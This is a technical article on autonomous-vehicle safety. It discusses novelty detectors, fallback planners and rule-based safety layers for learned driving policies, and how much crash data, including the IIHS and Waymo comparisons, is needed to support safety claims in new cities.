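| REDOUBT | 61.8 | 59.1 | 66.8 | 58.1 | 61.5 |

The two distance detectors missed about three quarters of the unfamiliar scenes. On PlanTF they missed nine out of ten, so they caught only about twice as many as random alarms at the same 5% rate would. REDOUBT did better but still missed more than 60% on average, and on GameFormer it was only slightly better than nearest neighbours. The results also varied widely between planners, so a threshold that works on one planner's features may be nearly useless on another's.

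False alarms in 5% of familiar scenes would also be troublesome. If the scene changed every 15 seconds, the car would raise a false alarm about once every five minutes of ordinary driving.

The unfamiliar scenes in this test are rare types of scenario, such as driving through a pick-up area without stopping. The experiment doesn't hold out a city, and the planners may have been trained on other recordings of the same streets. The results are therefore evidence about unusual events in known cities. A new city might be easier to detect, because so many things change at once, or harder, because an ordinary junction there may look much like one in the training data.

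### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar scenes would miss some failures. In one of REDOUBT's examples, the planner's left turn in dense traffic led to a collision, even though the training data included this type of scenario. Similarly, in the turning tests at simulated junctions, cars that failed were typically closer to the human path at their first wrong plan than cars that succeeded.

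A situation can even have exactly the same state as a demonstration and be more dangerous. In Chernova and Veloso's simulator, the state includes the gap to the car ahead but not that car's speed. At 60 mph, the learner closes on a car doing 20 mph twice as fast as on one doing 40 mph, so from the same gap it has half as long to change lanes, but the distance between the two states is zero because they differ only in the other car's speed.

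Many unfamiliar scenes are harmless. An unusually coloured house or a strange vehicle parked on a side street may put a scene far from the training data without affecting what the car should do. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the same distinction for perception errors. Missing a parked vehicle far from the car's planned path has no effect on safety, but missing a pedestrian on that path can be catastrophic. The paper warns that responding to every perception error with an emergency manoeuvre would be impractical.

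REDOUBT's plan check predicts violations directly, but it raises many false alarms. When set to catch 95% of the cases with an at-fault collision, it also raised an alarm in 58% of the cases without one. For leaving the road, the false alarm rate was 53% at the same catch rate. A simpler score based on the planner's confidence had false alarm rates of 83% for collisions and 74% for leaving the road.

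Wang, Zhou and colleagues also report that the complete system catches 90.5% of potentially unsafe cases. They count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the planner committed no violation, and unfamiliar scenes without violations contribute 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points. Familiar scenes with violations, which a distance threshold is bound to miss, contribute only 1.2 points. The catch rate is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

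### Measuring a threshold on held-out sites

A better test of a threshold compares its alarms with failures in places absent from the policy's training data. The engineer holds out whole sites, runs the policy there in closed-loop simulation, and records whether each run failed and whether the threshold would have ruled it out beforehand.

Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 runs. A threshold on distance from the training data would rule out 200 runs, including 40 of the failures. It would miss 20% of the failures and give false alarms in 160 of the 950 good runs, or 17%. Among the 800 runs it allows, the failure rate would be 1.25% instead of 5%. Ruling out 200 runs at random would leave the rate at about 5%, so this threshold helps predict failures.

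With the same threshold, a larger share of alarms are false when failures are rarer. If the policy failed once in 1,000 runs and the two error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 210 would precede a failure. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) used alarms to decide when a car should replace its current plan. The average time between alarms ranged from 3.6 seconds when following another vehicle to 5.2 seconds when stopping at a traffic light. A car can reasonably calculate a new plan that often, but the alarms would be far too frequent if each one stopped the car.

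The engineer should choose the threshold on one set of held-out sites and report its error rates on another. Otherwise the threshold will fit the peculiarities of the sites used to choose it. Reporting results for each site separately also helps, because 40 failures at one badly marked junction are closer to one piece of evidence than to 40.

Engineers can apply conformal reasoning to whole sites. For example, an engineer might test a policy at nine held-out sites, with the same number of runs at each. The engineer records the smallest distance from the training data at which the policy failed at each site, then sets the threshold just below the smallest of the nine values. If a tenth site is exchangeable with these nine, the chance that the same number of runs there will include a failure the threshold would miss is at most 1 in 10.

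The car would probably refuse to drive nearly everywhere, because a single failure close to the training data at any of the nine sites would force the threshold down to almost nothing. The sites are also probably not exchangeable, because operators don't choose cities at random. If they begin with wide roads and dry weather and leave the difficult cities for later, the tenth site will probably be harder than the first nine, and the 1-in-10 figure won't hold.

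## What can the car do once it no longer trusts its policy?

Chernova and Veloso's simulator paused whenever the learner asked its teacher for help. A real car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for every second it waits, so whatever it does in the meantime has to be safe.

Switching from the policy to a fallback helps only if the fallback drives better. In the earlier example, the distance threshold ruled out 200 of 1,000 runs, and the policy would have failed in 40 of those 200. If the fallback fails in 5% of the 200 runs, total failures across all 1,000 drop from 50 to 20. If it fails in 25%, they rise to 60. To reduce failures, the fallback has to fail in fewer than 20% of these runs, which are the ones least like the training data.

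The least disruptive response is for the car's own planner to choose a more cautious plan, which takes a little extra time. A rule-based override makes the car drive more slowly and rigidly. Stopping interrupts the trip and may block the road, and getting help from a human takes both time and staff.

### Choosing the plan that no model rates badly

The method that Filos and colleagues call robust imitative planning (RIP) keeps the learned planner but makes it pessimistic. They train several models, an ensemble, each on its own random resample of the same expert driving. In a scene $x$, model $k$ gives each candidate path $y$ a score $\log q_k(y \mid x)$, which is higher the more likely the expert would be to drive that path. In familiar scenes the models tend to agree, because the data constrain them all. Elsewhere they can differ, so the variance of their scores serves as a sign of novelty:

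$$u(y) = \text{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big].$$

The planner then picks the path whose worst score is best:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y\, \min_k\, \log q_k(y \mid x).$$

A second version maximises the average score instead. Both can include a term that rewards ending near the goal.

Suppose a car trained in a town without roundabouts reaches its first one, and three models score three plans.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
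|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the central island | −1 | −1 | −7 | −3 | −7 | 8 |
| Slow down and follow the curve | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Turn against the traffic | −0.5 | −8 | −8 | −5.5 | −8 | 12.5 |

Averaging the models' scores sends the car over the island, because two good scores outweigh one terrible one. Under the worst-case rule, the car follows the curve. A planner with only model 1 would turn against the traffic.

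The worst-case rule works here because model 3 gave the path through the island a low score. If all three models had learned from the same straight streets that roads continue straight ahead, they might all have scored that path highly, with almost no variance. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) similarly warns that models predicting what the car will observe next may agree even when a hidden vehicle makes the situation uncertain.

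Filos and colleagues also tried choosing from a library of 64 stored paths, which was 20 times faster than searching freely. This did no harm in familiar scenes but did not help in unfamiliar ones, which is another reason to be cautious about planners that retrieve their paths from recordings.

### CARNOVEL and later results

To test RIP, Filos and colleagues built a benchmark called CARNOVEL. Planners learn from drives by CARLA's rule-based autopilot in a simulated town, Town01, and then drive on hills, roundabouts, turns at odd angles and busy streets. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination without an infraction.

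| Planner | Abnormal turns | Busy towns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning with route commands | 65.7 | 5.5 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| One imitative model | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

Extra models alone don't explain the gain, because the optimistic version also used an ensemble and did worst on roundabouts. It is less clear whether averaging or using the worst case is better, because the two differed by only 4 drives out of 40 on hills (10 points) and 2 out of 50 on roundabouts.

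Another cloned planner received the simulator's true state instead of sensor data. It succeeded in 65.5% of drives in busy towns but in none of those on roundabouts, so perfect perception did not make up for an unfamiliar road shape.

A later planner has beaten most of these scores. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reported 76.4% in busy towns and at least 80% on both hills and roundabouts, though its 82.9% on abnormal turns was below RIP's best result. The planner uses no ensemble to detect novelty. It expresses each goal as a distance along the route and a distance to the side, so its paths bend with the road. The large improvement on roundabouts therefore came from depending less on familiar road shapes, not from a better response to doubt.

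More recent results with ensembles are modest. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simple rule based on uncertainty raised the driving score on another CARLA benchmark by 1.7%. *Mimir* (2025) notes that training several models makes this approach considerably more expensive to deploy.

### Checking the plan against rules

A rule-based override does not depend on the output of another learned model. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the general design, called Simplex, as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is at risk. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that practical systems will need some mechanism of this kind, because the published evidence for end-to-end planners consists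 mainly of benchmark results and offers few formal guarantees.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, put such a layer on a real car. Their planner learned by imitation from 300 hours of driving, and the layer checks every path before the car follows it:

- Acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), curvature and steering must stay within limits taken from vehicle tests.
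- The path must not run a stop sign or red light, violate another road user's right of way, or leave the drivable surface.
- The path must not overlap the forecast positions of other road users, and it must keep a minimum distance, time headway and time to collision.

A path that passes goes straight to the car's controller. If it fails any check, the layer generates alternatives along the lane that hold a speed, keep a distance or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and chooses the acceptable path $\tau^i$ closest to the rejected path $\bar\tau$:

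$$\tau = \arg\min_{\tau^i} \|\bar\tau - \tau^i\|_2 .$$

The car therefore brakes hard only if no milder option passes.

| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the rule-based layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving far more slowly than the human | 213.9 | 277.0 |

The 95% reduction in collisions was measured in closed-loop simulation on 80 hours of recordings from Palo Alto and San Francisco. The training data come from the same two cities, and the paper describes no geographic split between training and test data. The remaining rate is one collision every 217 miles, counting any approach within 5 centimetres of an obstacle or road boundary. If the recorded car averaged 15 mph, the whole test covered about 1,200 miles, and that rate is based on five or six collisions.

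The simulator also rebuilds each scene from the output of the car's perception system. A pedestrian the system missed would be absent from the simulation, so the simulated car could drive through that person's position without the simulator recording a collision. The 95% therefore measures how well the layer repairs bad plans, assuming the car perceived the scene accurately.

On the road, the car drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers on board, and the layer controlled it 7.9% of the time. At the collision rate from simulation, the car would have 0.7 collisions on average in 150 miles, so even a drive of that length without a collision would be weak evidence.

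### Building the safe set into the policy

A safety layer added after training can push the car into states from which the policy never learned to recover. In *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, Geiger and Straehle (2022) give the example of a policy that drifts too close to the car in front, where the only safe action the layer allows is a move onto the side strip. No training data show how to get back from there, so the car stays on the strip. Geiger and Straehle prove that in the worst case the cost of such errors grows with the square of the length of the drive, as it does in behaviour cloning. If the layer is present during training and the resulting policy matches the expert's distribution of states and actions to within $\varepsilon$, the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $2\varepsilon T$ times the maximum cost per step.

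Their method, FAGIL, therefore includes the layer in the policy from the start. It counts an action $a$ in state $s$ as safe if

$$w(s,a) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{\sigma}\, \max_{t}\, d(s_t) \le 0 .$$

Here $\pi$ is a fallback manoeuvre, such as emergency braking or a swerve, and $\sigma$ covers everything the other vehicles could do within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The function $d$ is minus the distance to the nearest vehicle or road edge. In words, at least one fallback must keep the car clear whatever the other vehicles do within those limits.

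The program can't test every action, so it divides the possible accelerations into boxes and tests the centre of each. A Lipschitz bound extends the result to the rest of the box. For example, if $w$ is −0.6 at the centre and changes by at most 2 per unit of acceleration, every action within 0.3 units is also safe. Finally, the program moves any action in an unsafe box to the nearest safe one. The car also stores its last verified fallback and carries it out if the program finds no safe box at the next moment.

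On drone recordings of a straight stretch of motorway, FAGIL never crashed or left the road, while standard versions of the same imitation method did so in 11% to 13% of runs. FAGIL's paths were roughly 30% further from the human drivers' paths than those of the standard versions. A version with the same safety layer added only after training also had no crashes and imitated the drivers almost as well as FAGIL, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the safety layer than for training with it.

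The 0% also depends on the setup. Geiger and Straehle excluded starts that were already unsafe and removed other vehicles once they were behind the car, reasoning that the car would not be to blame for a rear-end collision.

A milder approach penalises unsafe paths during training but doesn't forbid them. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues penalised leaving the lane and following too closely in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021). Their policy stayed in its lane where a behaviour-cloned policy drifted out within seconds, but it still broke the safety limits in several simulated tests.

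### Stopping, and asking for help

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Filos and colleagues examined crashes on CARNOVEL and found that ensemble disagreement was already a useful warning four seconds before the crash. At 50 km/h, the car would then have 56 metres left, enough for a controlled stop if the hazard isn't moving towards it.

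But a stationary car can be a hazard too, particularly inside a junction or just beyond a bend. FAGIL's results don't show whether a sudden stop would cause a rear-end collision, because the test included no vehicles behind the car. *Argus* (2025) mentions earlier work on strategies that park the car in a safe area instead. To find such an area, the car must interpret an unfamiliar road correctly when its ability to do so is in doubt.

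Human help is slower still, because a person in the driving seat has to notice the request, understand the scene and take over, and a remote helper must also wait for the car's camera images to arrive. It suits decisions that can wait, such as how to get round a blocked lane once the car has stopped.

AdaRIP, a variant of RIP, gets a path from an expert whenever its models' disagreement exceeds a threshold, then follows that path and uses it to update the models. Its success rate on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose as the expert supplied more paths. The expert was CARLA's autopilot program, so the experiment shows that the planner can learn from an expert's paths, but not that a human could supply them in time. Filos and colleagues acknowledge that the updates need many examples and can make the planner forget what it learned earlier.

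### When the picture of the scene is wrong

All of these responses assume that the car's picture of the scene is still accurate in the new place. RIP requires the car's exact position. SafetyNet relies on a detailed map, the perception system and forecasts of what other road users will do. FAGIL's worst case covers only what other vehicles could do within its assumed limits.

A wrong forecast can get past SafetyNet's checks. In one simulated failure, the last path to pass them had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path failed to leave a comfortable gap. Vitelli and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to the fact that the layer doesn't limit how close the car may get to lane boundaries and doesn't fully account for uncertainty about other drivers.

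Separate sensing can protect against some perception errors. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) injected a fault that hid an obstacle in the car's lane from the learned system. On its own, the learned system drove the car into a crash in every run. A safety layer that did not depend on the learned system's detection braked for the obstacle. A layer that used the learned system's list of obstacles would have missed it and accepted the plan.

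The car can test its policy against several forecasts of what nearby vehicles will do. Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, simulate one second ahead with each nearby vehicle in turn braking, holding its speed or accelerating. The learned policy drives only if the average collision rate across these simulations is below a limit. Otherwise, a rule-based driver takes over. Their merging policy collided in 48% of cases when it drove on its own. Under the strictest limits it caused no collisions, partly because the car used it less often. However, the simulations cover only three kinds of behaviour over one second, and a driver in a new city may do something else.

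### Do simple rules travel better?

Engineers can reply that a few simple rules depend less on local data than a learned policy does. This is clearly true of physical rules. The highest speed from which a car can stop within a distance $d$, braking at a rate $a$, is $\sqrt{2ad}$. For 20 metres and 4 m/s², that is about 45 km/h in both Boston and Singapore. Paths from a simple lane-following rule also stayed on the artificially bent roads, which the learned predictors' paths often left.

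SafetyNet also provides some support. Its safety layer kept collisions close to zero even when the planner had trained on only 5 hours of driving, and a planner in an unfamiliar city may be about as unreliable as one with very little training. But only the planner was worse in that experiment, while the map and the forecasts were as good as before.

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran the closest available test on unfamiliar scenes. They added five rules to a trained CARLA agent, covering obstacles on its planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, a safety guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one. They report that success rose by 15% and safety-critical collisions fell by up to 53% on Fail2Drive and Bench2Drive, with no loss in driving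 score.

Part of the guard doesn't need to recognise an obstacle. It treats any solid radar return on the planned path as a reason to brake, so an animal that the agent never saw in training can still trigger it. But the agent plans that path, and when it swings out around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower strip and lets the manoeuvre go ahead. Fail2Drive changes the hazard but keeps the street the same, so the result provides more evidence about unfamiliar events than about unfamiliar roads.

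Traffic rules carry over to new places less well than physics does. In *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) hand control to a rule-based planner when the learned plan looks risky, whether or not the scene is unfamiliar. This cut collisions by 89% in CARLA scenarios where another vehicle runs a red light, though the method relied partly on the simulator's true data on speeds, lanes and emergency vehicles. One of their rules makes the car give way to traffic from the right at junctions without lights, which is the law in some countries but not others. Unwritten customs are harder to encode. A right-of-way check written elsewhere could get Pittsburgh's left-turn custom wrong even if the car detected everything correctly.

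None of these experiments tests a rule-based layer in a city left out of its development. A direct test would run the same planner in such a city with and without the layer, once using the true positions of other road users and once using the car's own perception. If the layer prevented as many collisions as in its development cities when given true positions, but far fewer when relying on perception, the rules would have transferred and perception would be the weak point. If it did worse even with true positions, the rules or the forecasts would contain local assumptions that their designers had missed.

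## How much evidence does a safety claim for new roads need?

A trial in an unfamiliar city records how many miles the car drove and how many times it crashed. It usually records none of the worst kinds of crash, which could mean that the car is safe or that it hasn't driven far enough for its failures to show.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has serious crashes at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and that one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. The chance of driving $n$ miles without a crash is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

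$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no events in $n$ miles would be less than 5%.

A single event raises the bound considerably. The 3 becomes 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

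### How many miles to say anything about deaths?

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. For a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the answer is $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

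The human rate has changed little since. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, projects a rate of 1.10 for 2025 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. Potter reports an official estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. The full-year figure is the better one to use, because in most years the rate is lower in the first half than in the second.

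The requirement also depends on the place, because it takes more miles to show that a policy is no worse than human drivers where those drivers are safer. For the first quarter of 2026, NHTSA estimates 0.49 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.55 in Arizona. Showing that a policy matches these rates would take 611 million miles without a death in Massachusetts and 193 million in Arizona.

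A consultant argues on the blog Driverless Future that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, because one crash can kill several people. The objection is correct, because the rule of three assumes independent events and two deaths in the same car are not independent. The figures the blog cites show about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths, so the correction raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

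All of these distances assume that no death occurs, and driving them would show only that the car is probably no worse than people. Measuring its death rate takes many more miles. With $k$ deaths, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ of the measured rate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the 2025 human rate, that many deaths would take 8.7 billion miles.

### One million miles in a new city

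A million driverless miles without a death is almost no evidence about the death rate. The upper bound on that rate is still 3 deaths per million miles, about 270 times the human rate. A car as deadly as a human driver would complete the million miles without a death 98.9% of the time, and a car ten times as deadly would do so 90% of the time.

Claims about more frequent events take less driving to test. The table shows this for four types of event, using the rule of three. The last three human rates come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) and cover city streets in four areas where Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has run cars without a human driver.

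| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles without the event needed to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|
| A death (United States, 2025) | 0.011 | 272 million |
| Car involved in a fatal crash | 0.022 | 136 million |
| Car involved in an injury or fatal crash | 1.51 | 2.0 million |
| Car involved in a police-reported crash | 4.06 | 0.74 million |

The second rate is twice the first largely because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car. Counting once per car is right for a comparison with a robotaxi fleet, which reports every crash that one of its cars is in. Waymo uses an example to warn against mixing the two units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Comparing the rate at which a fleet's cars are in crashes with the rate of crashes would make the fleet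 look twice as dangerous as it is.

In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers soon after Kalra and Paddock published, Bishop (2016) argued for counting crashes. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when no human is driving, and he read from Kalra and Paddock's graph that about a million miles would be enough. This matches the table if there are no crashes in those miles. A single police-reported crash would raise the upper bound to 4.7 per million miles, above the human rate.

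Waymo's first million miles without a human driver fell short of that standard. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions that people would normally report to the police. A car that crashed at the human rate of 4.06 per million miles would have two or fewer such collisions in about 23% of million-mile trials, so the record was encouraging but not enough to distinguish the car from an average driver.

A low count of injury crashes also can't rule out that a driverless car kills more people than human drivers do, because a larger share of its crashes could be fatal. Among the human drivers in the table, about one in 69 injury or fatal crashes was fatal. Suppose a driverless car has 80% fewer of these crashes but each is six times as likely to be fatal, perhaps because the car avoids minor bumps but sometimes fails to see cross traffic at speed. Its fatal crash rate would be $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$ times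 the human rate.

### Carrying a record from one city to another

A crash rate from one city is an average over that city's roads. A new city has a different mix of roads, so an operator's crash rate elsewhere may not hold there, even if it is based on many miles.

Suppose a car has 1 crash per million miles on ordinary roads and 20 per million at one type of junction. In the old city that junction type accounts for 1% of the miles, so the overall rate is

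$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 20 = 1.19.$$

In the new city it accounts for 10%:

$$0.90 \times 1 + 0.10 \times 20 = 2.9.$$

The crash rate is 2.4 times as high although the car drives exactly as well as before.

The car's advantage over human drivers changes too. If human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles on ordinary roads and 20 at these junctions, their overall rate is 4.16 in the old city and 5.6 in the new one. The car's rate is 71% lower than theirs in the old city but only 48% lower in the new one. Applying a percentage from one place to another is therefore a prediction.

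In general, if $r_j$ is the crash rate on road type $j$ and $w_j^{\text{new}}$ is that type's share of the miles in the new city, the predicted rate is

$$R_{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_j^{\text{new}}\, r_j .$$

An equivalent method is to count each old crash as $w_j^{\text{new}}/w_j^{\text{old}}$ crashes. A crash at the dangerous junction type counts as ten, and a crash on an ordinary road counts as $0.90/0.99$, or about 0.91.

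The formula is valid if the old data include every road type in the new city, so that each type has an $r_j$, and if the rate within each type is the same in both places.

Barely meeting the first condition is not much better than failing it. Suppose the old record covers 10 million miles, but only 100,000 of them were at the dangerous junction type, where about two crashes happened. Two crashes in 100,000 miles are compatible with any rate from 2.4 to 72 crashes per million miles, so the new city's rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 8.1 per million, even if the rate on ordinary roads is known perfectly. If no crashes had happened at these junctions, the rule of three would still allow a rate as high as 30 per million there, which could add 3 per million to the new city's rate.

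The second condition is harder to check because "junction without lights" covers many layouts and local driving habits. Dividing the roads into finer types makes equal rates more plausible but leaves fewer miles for each type. The car may also do better on its old streets because it trained on them, as happened with the planners in Poh and colleagues' tests. An operator that has tuned its software for years in one city should expect a similar effect, though nobody has measured its size on a commercial fleet.

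An operator could treat the new city as another draw from the same pool as the old ones, instead of listing road types. This assumes the cities are exchangeable, but the way operators choose launch cities usually violates that assumption.

### What the insurers' institute found

The strongest independent evidence about a deployed fleet comes from a July 2026 preprint by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund.

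The main difficulty for Teoh and colleagues was that robotaxi companies and human drivers report crashes differently. A federal order made the companies report almost any physical contact, while people leave over half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed incidents on private property, incidents with a human driving and events that weren't really crashes. Three researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each of the remaining 736. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver on board.

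The human data came from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, with about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles. Both the human and Waymo data exclude motorways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
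| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.16–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.42–0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.11–0.63) |
| Austin | 0.56 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.03 (0.13–3.74) |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |

The interval for all cities combined comes from the study. The intervals for single cities are calculated from the crash counts, assuming the human rates are exact.

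The bottom row shows the 68% reduction that newspapers reported. The reduction was larger for crashes with a known injury, with a ratio of 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) based on 14 crashes. Waymo's cars rarely ran into the car in front, with a ratio of 0.09. They were also hit from behind less often than human drivers, with a ratio of 0.60, but the interval just includes 1. The ratio for crashes with cyclists was 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69), based on three crashes.

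The pooled figure obscures large differences between cities. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix. Pooling can also distort a comparison when the two sides drove different shares of their miles in each city, and Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but 43% of the human ones. The distortion is small here. Weighting the human city rates by Waymo's miles, as in the formula above, lowers the human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 and changes the reduction to 67%.

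Early data from a new city can be too limited to support a safety claim, as in Austin. After half a million miles, Waymo's rate there was 3% above the human rate, but the true ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth to almost four. In 2024, it was therefore too early to tell whether Waymo was safer than human drivers in Austin. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo deploys later, or to other companies.

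Only Waymo published enough about its miles to calculate a crash rate. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, had 41 driverless crashes that met the same standard, but they can't be converted to a rate without sufficient mileage data. A good record for Waymo is therefore weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

### Waymo's own figures

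Waymo publishes a larger comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 and also excludes motorways. It uses outcomes that are recorded fairly reliably for both human drivers and driverless cars, rather than judging which crashes people would report. It increases the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported.

| Outcome | Waymo rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
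|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The published differences imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had 1,024. If the benchmarks were exact, counts of this size would give 95% intervals of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious crashes and 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes. The benchmarks aren't exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

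Results are available for five cities.

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes, reduction | Serious crashes, reduction | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 71% | 90% | 9 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 90% | 94% | 32 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 65% | 100% | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 84% | 100% | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 87% | 100% | 1.9 |

The last column, the expected count, is the benchmark rate multiplied by the miles. It differs widely among the three cities with reductions of 100%, so the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. When there are no serious crashes, the rule of three bounds the true rate at 3 divided by the expected count, as a multiple of the human rate. This bound is about 0.3 in Los Angeles, 0.8 in Austin and 1.6 in Atlanta, so a car somewhat worse than people could have produced the Atlanta record.

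For injuries, though, the uncertainty about Austin is largely gone. Waymo's total there has grown from half a million miles in 2024, too few to draw any conclusion from, to 21 million, with about 11 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 68. A new city needs this kind of mileage before its own record means much, and Waymo accumulated it by carrying passengers after deciding to launch.

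The company has also driven almost 275 million miles, the distance that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical, but it does not claim a lower death rate. It says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities, and it doesn't report them separately. That distance would be enough only if there were no deaths, and the company's miles are spread over five cities and several years of software versions.

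### Do the two comparisons agree?

The IIHS and Waymo results differ in size but not in direction, and most of the difference comes from San Francisco. IIHS gives human injury crash rates of 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.73 in Los Angeles. Adding Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes raises these to 1.96 and 2.54, close to Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. The same adjustment gives 1.87 for San Francisco, where Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

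The two groups measured different places. IIHS used the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other cities around the bay. Waymo used local crash records and weighted each part of the city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. Dense districts have more crashes per mile. Waymo's method applies the reweighting formula to human drivers, with districts in place of road types. Teoh and colleagues note that the official mileage for San Francisco changed sharply in 2024, possibly because of an error.

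Waymo's approach is better in principle, because its cars drove mostly in the dense part. But the choice of benchmark matters a great deal, because San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. With a benchmark of 1.87 there, the reduction across all five cities would be about 71% instead of 82%, which is still large.

### Objections to the crash figures

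Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that Waymo's sample is too small compared with the billions of miles people drive. Waymo replies that the imbalance hardly matters, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. In its example, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles give a 71% reduction, and the interval around that estimate is practically the same whether the human data cover 100 million miles or several trillion. This is correct and answers the objection for common outcomes, but the sample is too small for deaths, and for serious injuries in a newer city.

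TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) notes that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues answer that it is legitimate to compare a car either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive, but that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe". A benchmark of sober, attentive drivers would require knowing how many miles such people drive, which no public source records.

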